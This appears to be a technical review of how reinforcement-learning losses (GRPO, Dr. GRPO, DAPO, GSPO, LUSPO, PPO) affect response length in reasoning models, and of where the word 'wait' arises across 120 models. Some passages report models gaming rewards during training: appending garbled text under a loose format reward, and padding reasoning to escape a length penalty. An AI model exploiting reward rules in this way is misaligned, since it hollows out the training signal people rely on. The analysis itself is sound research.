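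Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), drops both. Where typical code divides by the actual length of a response, theirs divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the four answers from the first example compare as follows:

| Answer | GRPO, per token | GRPO, whole answer | Dr. GRPO, per token | Dr. GRPO, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
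| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.01 | +1 | +0.00025 | +0.025 |
| Correct, 400 tokens | +0.0025 | +1 | +0.00025 | +0.1 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.005 | −1 | −0.00025 | −0.05 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −1 | −0.00025 | −0.25 |

The Dr. GRPO weights are all equal in size, so the "wait" that appears once in a right answer and once in a wrong one now gets a net weight of zero. The long wrong answer receives the largest total penalty because it has the most tokens. The small size of the weights doesn't matter, because a different constant would rescale them all together.

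Dropping the standard deviation removes a separate effect, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves, because the standard deviation is small for those questions.

### What happened without the divisions

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on MATH questions with each version of the loss, giving a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Response length rose along with reward under both losses. With GRPO, responses kept growing after the improvement in reward had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five maths benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter after training with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, without a loss of accuracy. The researchers plot these results but don't state the size of the reduction.

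Length still rose with reward under Dr. GRPO, so the biases can explain only part of the growth. The rest may have occurred because longer answers were correct more often. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the reduction came from removing the division by length, because Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation at the same time. That division gives extra influence to the hardest questions, which tend to produce long wrong answers.

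Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta. With GRPO, accuracy and length both increased, as they famously did for R1-Zero. Dr. GRPO largely removed the growth in length. They warn that, because of the bias, the GRPO curves alone could have led researchers to think that long reasoning had emerged in Llama models after extra pretraining on maths text. That pretraining did improve accuracy. After reinforcement learning with Dr. GRPO, the original Llama model averaged 6.8% on the five benchmarks, and the version with the most maths pretraining averaged 20.7%.

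The team also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for 27 hours on eight GPUs. It scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 with responses limited to 3,000 tokens. OpenReasoner-Zero-7B, another zero-RL model, scored 13.3% with a limit of 8,000 tokens. The two projects differed in much more than their loss, but the result shows that a model of this size could get a score that was high for early 2025 without very long answers.

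The same bias appears in implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipped ratio. PPO's formula sums over tokens without dividing by length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they examined (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) divide by response length. They suspect developers carried the habit over from pretraining, where text is packed into sequences of one fixed length and averaging over tokens is harmless. SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero had both reported growing responses under PPO, but because their code contains the same division as GRPO, those reports don't show that responses would grow without it.

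The lengths that Liu and colleagues measured for DeepSeek-R1-Zero suggest that the bias doesn't fully explain its longer answers. Correct and wrong answers both became about eight times as long, even though dividing the loss by response length favours short correct answers. Some of the lengthening could have spread from wrong answers to correct ones, since a model can't reliably predict while writing whether its answer will be right.

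### Where the extra tokens go

The theory more specifically predicts that wrong answers should account for most of the growth in length. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) checked this in *RL in Name Only?* using Countdown, a game where the player combines three or four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. As they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO, the number of wrong answers fell. Wrong answers first became shorter on average, then much longer, while correct answers grew only slightly.

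Part of the lengthening of wrong answers could be selection, since the problems that an improving model still gets wrong are increasingly the hard ones. Samineni and colleagues' other training runs help somewhat to separate selection from the effect of the training method. They repeatedly fine-tuned the same model on its own answers in two ways. One made correct answers more probable and wrong ones less probable, and it also produced long wrong answers. The other used only the correct answers, and lengths stayed about the same.

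The growth therefore seems to depend on training against wrong answers. The length bias predicts this, but such training could lengthen responses for other reasons. The model trained only on correct answers was also considerably weaker, scoring 53.6% on Countdown against 71.4% for GRPO, so selection would have affected it less. A Dr. GRPO run on the same game would have been a cleaner test.

*R²PO* (2026) reports a much smaller effect early in training. After 100 steps of GRPO, correct answers to grade-school maths problems still averaged 212 tokens, while the average for wrong answers rose from 281 to 295. The test had only 100 questions, so a few unusually long wrong answers could produce that difference.

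If the bias adds useless tokens, removing it should reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces and trained it on either only its correct answers or only its wrong ones, where the bias should have the most one-sided effect. Training on wrong answers raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 28.8% to 35.0% with standard GRPO and to 33.2% without the bias. Training on correct answers raised it to 34.0% and 33.7%, respectively. The small drops could be noise, and most of the gain from training remained without the bias.

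### Weighting by response or by token

*DAPO* describes the same problem. GRPO's averaging gives each token in a long response less weight, so the model learns little from a good long solution and isn't penalised enough for a bad one. The researchers noticed that excessively long responses often contained gibberish or repeated words. They blame the averaging for an "unhealthy increase" in length and in the randomness of the model's output.

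DAPO adds up the loss over all the tokens in the group and divides once by the total number of tokens. In the four-answer example, the total is 1,700, so every token gets a weight of 1/1,700, or about 0.0006, with a plus or minus sign. Like Dr. GRPO, DAPO weights tokens equally within a question, but a token in a group of long answers counts for less than one in a group of short answers because the total is larger. DAPO also keeps the division by the standard deviation.

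The researchers added this change after several others. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 41% to 42% with it, while the full set of changes raised accuracy from 30% to 50%. They valued it mainly because training became more stable and length grew in what they considered a healthier way. The system already penalised overlong responses directly by then, which may have left less for the new loss to correct.

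Practitioners still disagree about which kind of averaging causes the bias. The formulas show that averaging within each response spreads the penalty for a long wrong answer thinly over its tokens, while token-level averaging gives every token in the group the same size of penalty or reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, instead attributes this effect to token-level averaging and recommends averaging within each response first when length creeps up and accuracy stays flat.

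The guide is right that a long response has more total influence on the loss under token-level averaging, whether the answer is correct or wrong. But a developer who followed the guide's advice would bring back the division by response length that Dr. GRPO removes.

### GSPO and the argument that the bias hardly matters

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, accept that GRPO has this bias but consider its effect on training "not very significant" because, they argue, correct and wrong answers contribute about equally to the gradient in each step.

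The formula supports the premise, because advantages in a group always add up to zero and, under GRPO, the total weight of a response equals its advantage. Before clipping, the contributions of correct and wrong answers therefore cancel exactly at any level of accuracy. In the first example, the two correct answers contribute +2 in total and the two wrong ones −2. In the mostly correct group, three correct answers at +0.58 each balance one wrong answer at −1.73.

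Even with equal totals, correct answers could become shorter and wrong ones longer, with little change in the overall average. Samineni and colleagues' separate curves for correct and wrong answers are therefore more informative, and they show wrong answers getting longer. Liu, Yin and colleagues did not compare GRPO training with and without the division, so only their argument supports their claim.

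The equal total weight of correct and wrong answers also complicates a view they share with Xiao and colleagues, that low accuracy makes responses longer and high accuracy makes them shorter. As wrong answers become rarer, each one gets a larger negative advantage, which keeps the two totals equal.

Their main concern is a different algorithm, Group Sequence Policy Optimization, or GSPO, which Alibaba's Qwen team developed for more stable training. GSPO replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole response:

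s_i = (new probability of response i / old probability of response i)^(1/L_i)

J = (1/G) Σ_i min( s_i · A_i , clip(s_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i )

The ratio s_i is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The objective no longer explicitly divides by length, but the exponent 1/L_i reintroduces the division in the gradient. Each token therefore has a weight of s_i · A_i / L_i, as *HISPO* (2026) also shows. At the first update, s_i is 1, so this weight is the same as in GRPO.

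When s_i moves out of the clipping range, every token in the response stops contributing. The Qwen team reports that GSPO clips about a hundred times the fraction of tokens that GRPO does, yet trains more efficiently.

The upper limit removes correct responses from the update once they have become much more probable, and the lower limit removes wrong responses once they have become much less probable. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) derives this case by case. Developers often set the upper limit further from 1 than the lower one, a technique from *DAPO* called clip-higher. Liu, Yin and colleagues, for example, allowed ratios from 0.998 to 1.0025. The probability of a correct response can therefore change more before the response is removed, and more wrong responses than correct ones drop out of the update.

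According to Liu, Yin and colleagues, correct responses dominate the gradient in this way. Among correct responses, dividing by length favours short ones, so responses shrink during training. The same factor that can lengthen wrong answers under GRPO would then shorten answers generally under GSPO.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model for images and text, with both GRPO and GSPO under otherwise identical settings. Responses grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO. When the researchers added a set of harder maths problems to the training questions, responses grew under GSPO too, so clipping alone doesn't determine whether responses get longer or shorter.

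### LUSPO

The remedy that Liu, Yin and colleagues propose is Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization, or LUSPO, which multiplies each response's term in the GSPO objective by the response's length. This cancels the 1/L_i in the gradient, so tokens in long and short responses count equally if their advantages and ratios are the same. Average accuracy and response length compare as follows:

| Model and test | GRPO | GSPO | LUSPO | Tokens, GSPO | Tokens, LUSPO |
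|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, four maths benchmarks | – | 37.3% | 41.3% | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, AIME 2024 and 2025 | – | 68.0% | 80.0% | 6,757 | 11,014 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, six visual benchmarks | 44.0% | 43.6% | 45.6% | – | – |

The gain for the 30-billion-parameter model is large, and most of it comes from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 59.2% to 76.3%. LUSPO's advantage over GRPO on visual problems is less solid, because it did worse on two of the six benchmarks and most of the average gain came from one, LogicVista, where it improved by 7.2 points. With the harder question set, GSPO's responses did not shrink, but LUSPO still beat it on average, by 45.9% to 43.6%, so LUSPO's benefit is not limited to preventing collapse.

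Liu, Yin and colleagues interpret the faster growth in response length under LUSPO as a sign of greater capability, and argue that longer responses give the model more room to explore. Models trained with LUSPO were more accurate in their experiments. But Dr. GRPO also removed the division by length, and responses became shorter while accuracy held up. Equalising the weight of tokens can lengthen or shorten responses, depending on the rest of the algorithm and on the questions, so a change in length after changing the loss is poor evidence of how well the model reasons.

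*ReSPO* (2026) describes another effect of length that LUSPO does not remove. Suppose each token in two responses has become 0.1% more probable since the model wrote them. The probability of a 100-token response has then risen by about 10%, and that of a 5,000-token response has risen nearly 150-fold. GSPO assigns both the same ratio, 1.001, because the exponent averages the change over the tokens. LUSPO uses the same ratio, so its correction for how much the model has changed still depends on length.

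Both kinds of loss remained in use in 2026. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of multi-stage training, used GSPO throughout, while *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) used DAPO with its token-level average. Length curves from two projects like these could differ even if the models, questions and rewards were the same.

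## Ring-Zero and other training runs in which length outgrew reward

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) describes scaling zero-RL up to a model with a trillion parameters, and a second run on a model with 104 billion. The team made its controlled comparisons on the smaller model to save computing time. The paper also documents several settings in which responses kept growing while reward barely moved.

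### Four stages of training

In the first stage, Tang and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that sums the loss over all tokens without dividing by response length. They wanted longer answers because base models tend to write short ones, and they doubled the token limit every 800 steps, from about 4,000 to 64,000. Responses eventually became so long and repetitive that training grew unstable.

The team then went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on traces from the first-stage model. To prepare these traces, they took the shortest correct response to each question and had the model delete whatever it judged redundant. They then ran another round of reinforcement learning, this time dividing each response's loss by its length, as the original GRPO does. A final round taught the model three modes with different token limits.

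Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% after the first stage to 88.1% after the fine-tuning and 92.5% after the second round of reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, accuracy was 89.1% after the first stage alone, compared with 77.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The fine-tuning raised accuracy while making traces shorter, so some of the first-stage length was probably unnecessary. But the fine-tuning used only correct responses, which could explain the accuracy gain by itself.

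### Text outside the reasoning

Ring-Zero's reward gave one point for a correct answer and one for following a format. The team tried two formats. Under the looser one, the model only had to put its reasoning between a pair of tags, and response length rose rapidly while reward stagnated. The researchers read the responses and found that the model gave its answer, then continued with garbled text and never wrote the end token. The stricter format prevented this runaway growth by giving the answer its own tags and requiring the response to stop after the last one.

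The garbage carried no penalty under the looser format, and in a correct response it even received the same positive advantage as the rest of the text. A plot of response length would have included this growth, even though none of it was reasoning.

In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Yuyuan Zeng, Yufei Huang and colleagues at Tencent (2025) describe a related problem. They trained Qwen3 base models on maths and science questions together with open-ended prompts, such as writing tasks. A language model served as the reward model for the open-ended answers, scoring them from −5 to 5. Such reward models tend to favour long answers, and the answers grew needlessly long without substantial reasoning.

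The Tencent team responded with two length penalties. One starts when the answer exceeds the reasoning by 512 tokens and reaches its maximum at 2,048; the other applies to any answer over 1,024 tokens. The team also gradually raised the overall token limit from 2,048 to 24,576, and length then grew more steadily. But a model can avoid the first penalty by lengthening its reasoning to match a long answer, so the longer reasoning in this run is partly a result of the penalty.

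### Token limits and "length inertia"

On the smaller Ring-Zero model, Tang and colleagues compared token limits of about 16,000 and 32,000. Responses were nearly twice as long on average under the higher limit, but reward was only marginally better. They conclude that the model uses however many tokens it is allowed, on easy and hard problems alike. The averages don't quite support that, because the 16,000 limit lowers the average by itself when it cuts off long responses, and an average can't show which problems received the extra tokens.

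The team also tracked the length of responses to simple questions that the model answered correctly at its first attempt. These responses kept getting longer as training continued, a pattern the team calls "length inertia". Easy problems therefore seem to have been getting longer answers in this run, a possibility that DeepSeek's average length curve for R1-Zero could neither confirm nor rule out.

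The team argues that the token-level loss gives longer responses more credit, so the model learns to write more as a safe way to collect reward. This explanation is incomplete for questions the model has mastered, because groups in which every response is correct have zero advantages. Length growth on those questions must come from training on the others.

Selection may also have contributed to the increase in length. The researchers appear to have picked the solved questions afresh from each batch, so as the model improved, that group would have included harder questions, which need longer answers. Tracking one fixed set of easy questions would have ruled this out.

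### What the extra text contains

Researchers were already asking in March 2025 whether longer responses contain more checking. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Weihao Zeng, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues (2025) applied zero-RL to ten base models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, with about 8,000 maths problems each. Accuracy improved in all ten models, and response length grew in nine. Responses did not get longer in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could handle only about 4,000 tokens of text, but its average score on six benchmarks still rose from 37.2% to 59.5%.

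Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o look for four behaviours in the responses: backtracking, verification, setting subgoals, and enumeration, which means working through all the possible cases. The growth in length had different contents in different models:

| Base model | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | Verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% to about 50% of responses |
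| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B | Verification and enumeration became about three to four times as common |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.5B | Subgoal setting became about four to five times as common |
| Qwen2.5-7B and 32B | Little change; the behaviours were common from the start |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Behaviours stayed rare; many responses hit the token limit, with gibberish in mixed languages |

A length curve alone would not distinguish the first row from the last. Mistral-7B is a further complication because its average accuracy rose from 5.3% to 18.6%, mostly through gains on grade-school problems.

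GPT-4o's labels also have weaknesses. It was prompted to look actively for beneficial behaviours, which may have inflated the figures, and a longer response has more room to contain at least one. However, the larger Qwen models wrote more without showing more of these behaviours, so the labels did not simply follow length.

For DeepSeek-Math-7B, the researchers also tracked a list of reflection words, including "wait", "recheck", "alternatively" and "however". The share of responses with these words stayed low and nearly flat, while the behaviours that GPT-4o identified rose markedly. When the researchers read the responses themselves, they found that the model often recalculated a result or tried another case without using any listed word. The word count therefore missed most of the change in this model, although it can exaggerate reflection in other cases.

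When Zeng and colleagues deducted a point from any response that didn't put its answer in a box, Llama-3.1-8B's responses also lengthened rapidly without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Ring-Zero's strict format had the opposite effect, probably because it required the response to stop, while the box rule penalized a weak model for correct answers in the wrong layout. Training Mistral-7B on problems that were too hard for it had the same result as the box rule, and so did sampling only one or four responses per question when training the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

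### How PPO lengthens answers to unsolved problems

A month later, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, offered an explanation for growth on problems that are too hard. Their main analysis concerns PPO, which computes advantages differently from GRPO. A second network, the value function *V*, estimates at each token what reward the response will earn. Every token then has an error δ, the change in this estimate from one token to the next. At the last token the actual reward *r* arrives, and the error is R = r − V. A token's advantage combines its own error with the later ones, which a factor λ between 0 and 1 discounts step by step:

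A_t = δ_t + λ · δ_(t+1) + λ² · δ_(t+2) + …

The final error *R* thus enters the last token's advantage in full, the previous token's at λ, the one before that at λ², and so on. Over a long response these weights add up to about 1/(1 − λ). Because the loss is an average over the *T* tokens of the response, it comes to roughly

L ≈ −R / (T · (1 − λ))

plus a contribution from the smaller errors along the way. For a wrong answer with a negative reward, Fatemi and colleagues argue, *R* is negative, so the loss is positive and shrinks as the response gets longer. With λ = 0.95 and R = −0.5, it is about 0.01 for 1,000 tokens and 0.005 for 2,000. For a correct answer the sign flips, and a shorter response has the lower loss. If λ is 1, the weights add up to *T* and cancel the division, so the main term no longer depends on length.

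The *T* in the formula comes from averaging over tokens, the same division that Liu and colleagues found in open-source PPO code. Without this division, the main term would be about the same for any long response.

But the argument compares the loss at different lengths, whereas training changes the probabilities of tokens in responses the model has already written. A lower loss for long responses therefore doesn't by itself mean that an update will produce them. The smaller errors could also outweigh the main term when *T* is large, because the bound on their contribution doesn't shrink with length.

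The experiment is more convincing. Fatemi and colleagues trained a model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response received a reward of −0.5. Responses still grew longer, and the growth can't have come from longer answers being correct more often.

With GRPO, four such problems had the opposite effect, and responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Because the advantages were all zero, only the KL penalty for drifting from a reference model remained. The researchers suspect that shorter responses incur a smaller penalty.

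They also trained on three sets of four AIME problems that the model could sometimes solve, with initial success rates of 37.5%, 25% and 16%. Under both algorithms and on all three sets, accuracy rose as responses became shorter. They therefore proposed a short second phase of training on a few solvable problems. PPO on eight problems cut the average response of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 12,104 to 6,752 tokens on AIME 2024, and from 4,842 to 1,965 on 500 MATH problems. Accuracy fell from 32.5% to 30.0% on AIME and from 84.2% to 81.0% on MATH. All the maths scores dropped slightly. The paper describes accuracy as preserved or improved, but the improvement came from multiple-choice science questions.

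Fatemi and colleagues therefore reverse the usual account of R1-Zero's curves. In their account, negative rewards make responses longer, some of the longer responses happen to reach the right answer, and training then reinforces those. This would also make length and accuracy rise together.

### Conflicting evidence about dividing by length

Ring-Zero's developers attribute the uncontrolled growth in response length to the token-level loss and say that dividing the loss by response length stopped it. Liu and colleagues argue that the same division makes wrong answers longer, and Dr. GRPO removes it.

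The trillion-parameter run can't settle the matter, because Tang and colleagues changed the loss and dropped the KL penalty at the same time, just after fine-tuning the model on shortened traces. It is also unclear whether dropping the penalty would lengthen or shorten responses. The collapse to 80 tokens suggests that a KL penalty can shorten them, but *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that GRPO's responses were especially short when the penalty was small.

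On the 104-billion-parameter model, however, the team compared the two losses separately. Length grew with the token-level loss and stayed flat with division by response length, so at this scale the loss alone made a difference, in the direction they describe. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* likewise found consistently longer responses with DAPO's token-level loss than with GRPO, though not necessarily more accurate ones. Zeng and colleagues had also removed the division by response length before training their ten models, and responses still grew longer in nine of them.

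Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, supply a formula that helps to reconcile these results. If *k* of the *G* responses to a question are correct, DAPO's token-level objective is proportional to

(√(k(G − k)) / N) · (T₊ · d₊ − T₋ · d₋)

Here *N* is the total number of tokens, T₊ and T₋ are the average lengths of correct and wrong responses, and d₊ and d₋ are the average per-token terms for each group, before multiplying by the advantage. Dividing by response length removes T₊ and T₋ from the formula, so correct and wrong responses balance. Without that division, the group with longer responses dominates.

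Suppose correct responses average 250 tokens and wrong ones 600. The wrong responses then have 2.4 times the weight, and training mainly discourages long wrong answers, which would limit growth in length, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments. If a base model instead tends to fail with short, hasty answers and succeed with longer ones, the correct responses have more weight and training mainly reinforces long responses. Ring-Zero may have started this way, since its base model rarely worked step by step. Separate length curves for correct and wrong answers would show whether it did.

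Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, while Ring-Zero kept it under both losses. This difference may matter too, because the division gives more weight to rare successes on hard questions, and those may well be long.

Huang and colleagues tested both kinds of averaging on two models and two sets of training problems. The token-level loss reached the higher peak accuracy in three of the four combinations, but at the last step, dividing by response length gave higher accuracy in three of the four. The differences were under three percentage points. Huang and colleagues attribute the mixed results to how much response lengths vary and to the gap between correct and wrong answers. Their compromise averages over tokens separately among correct and wrong responses, then weights each average by the number of responses. It had the best final accuracy in three of the four combinations.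 The experiments compared accuracy, so they don't directly show which loss produces longer responses.

### Where longer responses scored higher

Ring-Zero also provides evidence that length can buy accuracy. In the last stage of training, Tang and colleagues gave the trillion-parameter model low, medium and high modes, which a user selects through the system prompt. The model trained with limits of about 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens in these modes, and it scored as follows:

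| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 2,353 | 8,085 | 20,817 |
| AIME 2026 | 68.8% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 61.3% | 80.4% | 86.3% |
| Mean of all seven benchmarks | 64.0% | 82.8% | 85.6% |

HMMT is a competition for high-school students run by Harvard and MIT students. The paper gives one average token count per mode and does not specify which problems it covers. Dividing the AIME 2026 gains by these counts would be misleading, because the counts are not specific to AIME 2026 answers.

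Moving from medium to high mode gained only 0.6 points on AIME 2026, the smallest gain on any benchmark, compared with 5.9 on the February 2025 HMMT. Across all seven benchmarks, the first increase in length raised scores by nearly 19 points. The second added more than twice as many tokens as the first but raised scores by fewer than 3 points. High mode still scored better than medium on every benchmark.

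The same model attempted the same problems in every mode, so differences between models or in the mix of questions can't explain these gains. But the modes differ in more than length, since each had its own prompt and its own tier of training questions. In the low mode, the model may also reach the length limit or guess on problems it would have solved with more room. The large first gain is therefore better evidence that too little space hurts performance than that writing more helps when there is already enough.

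The pattern was different between models. On AIME problems that Ring-Zero and four other models all solved, Ring-Zero averaged 6,368 tokens, less than half as many as the others. Two of those other models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, scored higher than Ring-Zero on AIME 2026, at 95.3% and 96.4%, while a third, MiniMax M2.7, scored lower, at 89.8%.

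## Where "wait" comes from: 120 models traced through training

In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, "wait" went from nearly absent to frequent during one training run. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to reconsider its work, or it may have amplified a habit the base model already had. To find out where the word comes from, Kou and colleagues measured how often 120 models write it and, where possible, compared each model with its starting point. They found that reinforcement learning almost never introduces "wait" into a model that lacks it, though accuracy still rises substantially.

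### How the study counts "wait"

Kou and colleagues could trace OLMo-3 7B most completely because the Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints from every stage of its training. For most other models, they compared a released base model with a final model that its developers had produced by zero-RL, fine-tuning on traces, or both. They also ran zero-RL themselves on several Qwen models.

The models answered problems from MATH-500, a standard set of 500 MATH problems, usually two to eight times each. Kou and colleagues searched the finished text for every spelling of "wait", because models split "Wait," and "wait" into different tokens. Their main measure is how often the word appears per 1,000 tokens.

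"Wait" counts as absent if it occurs less than once per 20,000 tokens, a rate of 0.05 per 1,000. Models fine-tuned on traces typically write it about 70 times as often as this threshold. A zero-RL run counts as having introduced the word if the base model is below the threshold, the final model is at or above it, and their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

Kou and colleagues fixed this rule before they evaluated other groups' zero-RL models. Some of those models then scored far below their published accuracy, so the researchers added a second rule, which counts a released run only if it reaches at least half its published accuracy in their own evaluation and fewer than 20% of its responses hit the token limit. Adding a rule partway through a study can bias the result, but this one makes little difference. With the rule, 17 of 18 runs stay below the threshold, compared with 22 of 23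 without it.

The reinforcement-learning runs used models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics in English with rewards for the final answer. R1-Zero was far larger, so the study can't establish how it came to write "wait".

### Accuracy gains without the word

The 18 zero-RL runs start from nine Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral base models that hardly ever write "wait". Kou and colleagues report a median accuracy gain of 42.9 points. The clearest case is Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, whose accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 10.8% to 91.4%. The final model wrote "wait" 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens, and its base model never wrote it in about 424,000 tokens.

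Reflection words such as "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not replace "wait". In the researchers' own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, the final models used "however" for at least 99.6% of the sentence openings that might signal a revision.

Part of the gain in accuracy comes from the prompts. Open-Reasoner-Zero's base model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 10.8% with that project's template but 35.8% and 50.4% in the settings that Kou and colleagues used for other models with the same base. A second study allows a direct comparison. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the version of it that Liu and colleagues had trained with Dr. GRPO, a pair that is also among the 18 runs:

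| Study | Base model | After zero-RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kou and colleagues | 24.6% | 72.6% | 48.0 points |
| Kim and colleagues | 60.6% | 74.2% | 13.6 points |

The two studies report similar results for the trained model, so most of the discrepancy comes from the base model, which did much better when Kim and colleagues gave it only the question. The median of 42.9 points therefore probably overstates how much the models' reasoning improved. But even a 14-point gain shows that accuracy can improve without "wait".

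Kim and colleagues also counted a wider set of 27 phrases, including "alternatively", "however", "make sure" and "let's check". They drew 256 responses to each MATH-500 question from this pair and from Qwen2.5-3B before and after their own GRPO training. That training raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 54.9% to 63.6%. In both pairs, the trained model used substantially fewer reflection phrases per response while average length barely changed, so the rate must have fallen too.

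The phrase counts appear only in plots, without exact figures. In the 1.5-billion-parameter comparison, the trained model received a different prompt from the base model, which could explain some of the drop. The 3-billion-parameter comparison used the same prompt for both models.

Fewer reflection phrases might have meant worse reasoning that happened to reach more correct answers. To check this, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter base model on up to eight correct responses per training question. Fine-tuning on the base model's own responses raised its test accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.4%, while fine-tuning on the trained model's responses raised it to 74.2%, close to the trained model's own 74.8%.

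All the responses in both sets were correct, and each model had solved about 97% of the training questions at least once in 256 attempts, so the two sets covered nearly the same questions. The trained model's responses were evidently better teaching material, even though they were not longer and contained fewer reflection phrases. Kim and colleagues did not identify what made them better.

### The exception: Qwen3-4B-Base

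General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B was the only zero-RL run that crossed the threshold. "Wait" appeared once in 434,190 tokens from its base model. Training raised accuracy from 71.2% to 79.0% and the rate of "wait" to 0.29 per 1,000 tokens. Most occurrences begin a self-correction, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." The rate varied between 0.14 and 0.37 when Kou and colleagues changed the sampling settings, but it stayed above the threshold.

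They suspect that this base model could already produce the word but rarely did. Qwen's developers describe a late stage of pretraining with more science, coding, reasoning and synthetic text, but they don't make clear whether it included reasoning traces.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later reported a much larger increase in the rate of "Wait" from the same base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. After GRPO training, the model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3%, and the number of "Wait"s rose from 0.3 to 5.7 per response. Responses also doubled in length, from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens, so the rate rose nearly tenfold, from about 0.09 to 0.88 per 1,000 tokens. When Kou and colleagues ran GRPO on this base model, the rate on MATH-500 went from 0.02 to 0.03.

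The two groups used different training problems, test problems and sampling temperatures, any of which could explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues measured a rate above the 0.05 threshold in the base model, so their run would not count as a test of a base model without "wait". Whether a model lacks the word therefore depends partly on the problems and settings. The finding that 17 of 18 runs stayed below the threshold is more reliable for Qwen2.5 models, where the rate is almost zero before and after training, than for Qwen3-4B-Base.

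Zhang and colleagues also looked at what else reinforcement learning had changed. They had the base model generate each response and compared its most probable next token with the trained model's at every step. Where the two differed, at about 4% of positions, they used the trained model's token. This hybrid scored 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

They then examined 19 problems that the base model failed in all 16 attempts and the hybrid solved at least once. The successful responses contained 9,099 substitutions that altered the text. Three quarters were ordinary changes of wording. Opening and pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait", and words beginning with "Re-", made up 2.6% in total.

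"Wait" may still matter despite its small share, because one word can redirect everything the model writes after it. In one successful response, an inserted "Wait" introduced a check for double-counting. But counting such words misses nearly all the differences between the hybrid's text and the base model's.

### Mid-training and fine-tuning on traces

OLMo-3 was already using "wait" before reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues found at most 0.04 occurrences per 1,000 tokens during pretraining. The rate rose to 4.03 after mid-training, in which developers continue pretraining on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of text, and to 4.94 in the finished base model.

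According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, about 8.3 billion of the 100 billion tokens in that mix were reasoning traces, in roughly 3.3 million documents. Some came from existing collections of traces by models such as QwQ and Gemini. The developers included them to prepare the base model for later training, including zero-RL. Even a zero-RL run on OLMo-3 therefore starts from a model that has trained on many worked solutions.

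The timing suggests that the traces supplied the word but doesn't prove it. The same stage added large amounts of maths, code and question-answering data, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 0.1% to 35.7%. Human readers judged 15 of 27 sampled uses of "wait" to be reflective after mid-training, compared with 2 of 27 before it. That is 56%, below the 75% that Kou and colleagues had required to describe the new uses as reflective.

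Retraining the model without the traces would be a stronger test. The OLMo-3 developers did something close to this when they removed both the traces and the instruction data from an earlier version of the mix. The average score on maths benchmarks was 43.1 without them and 48.7 with them, but the developers did not report word rates. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) edits training data and retrains the model to study how short openings come to elicit reasoning. The same method could trace "wait" to particular kinds of text.

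Other base models fit the pattern. MiMo-7B-Base and SmolLM3-3B-Base, whose developers included reasoning data in pretraining, write "wait" 4.95 and 4.18 times per 1,000 tokens. The older OLMo-2 7B base writes it 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and the models its developers built on it never do.

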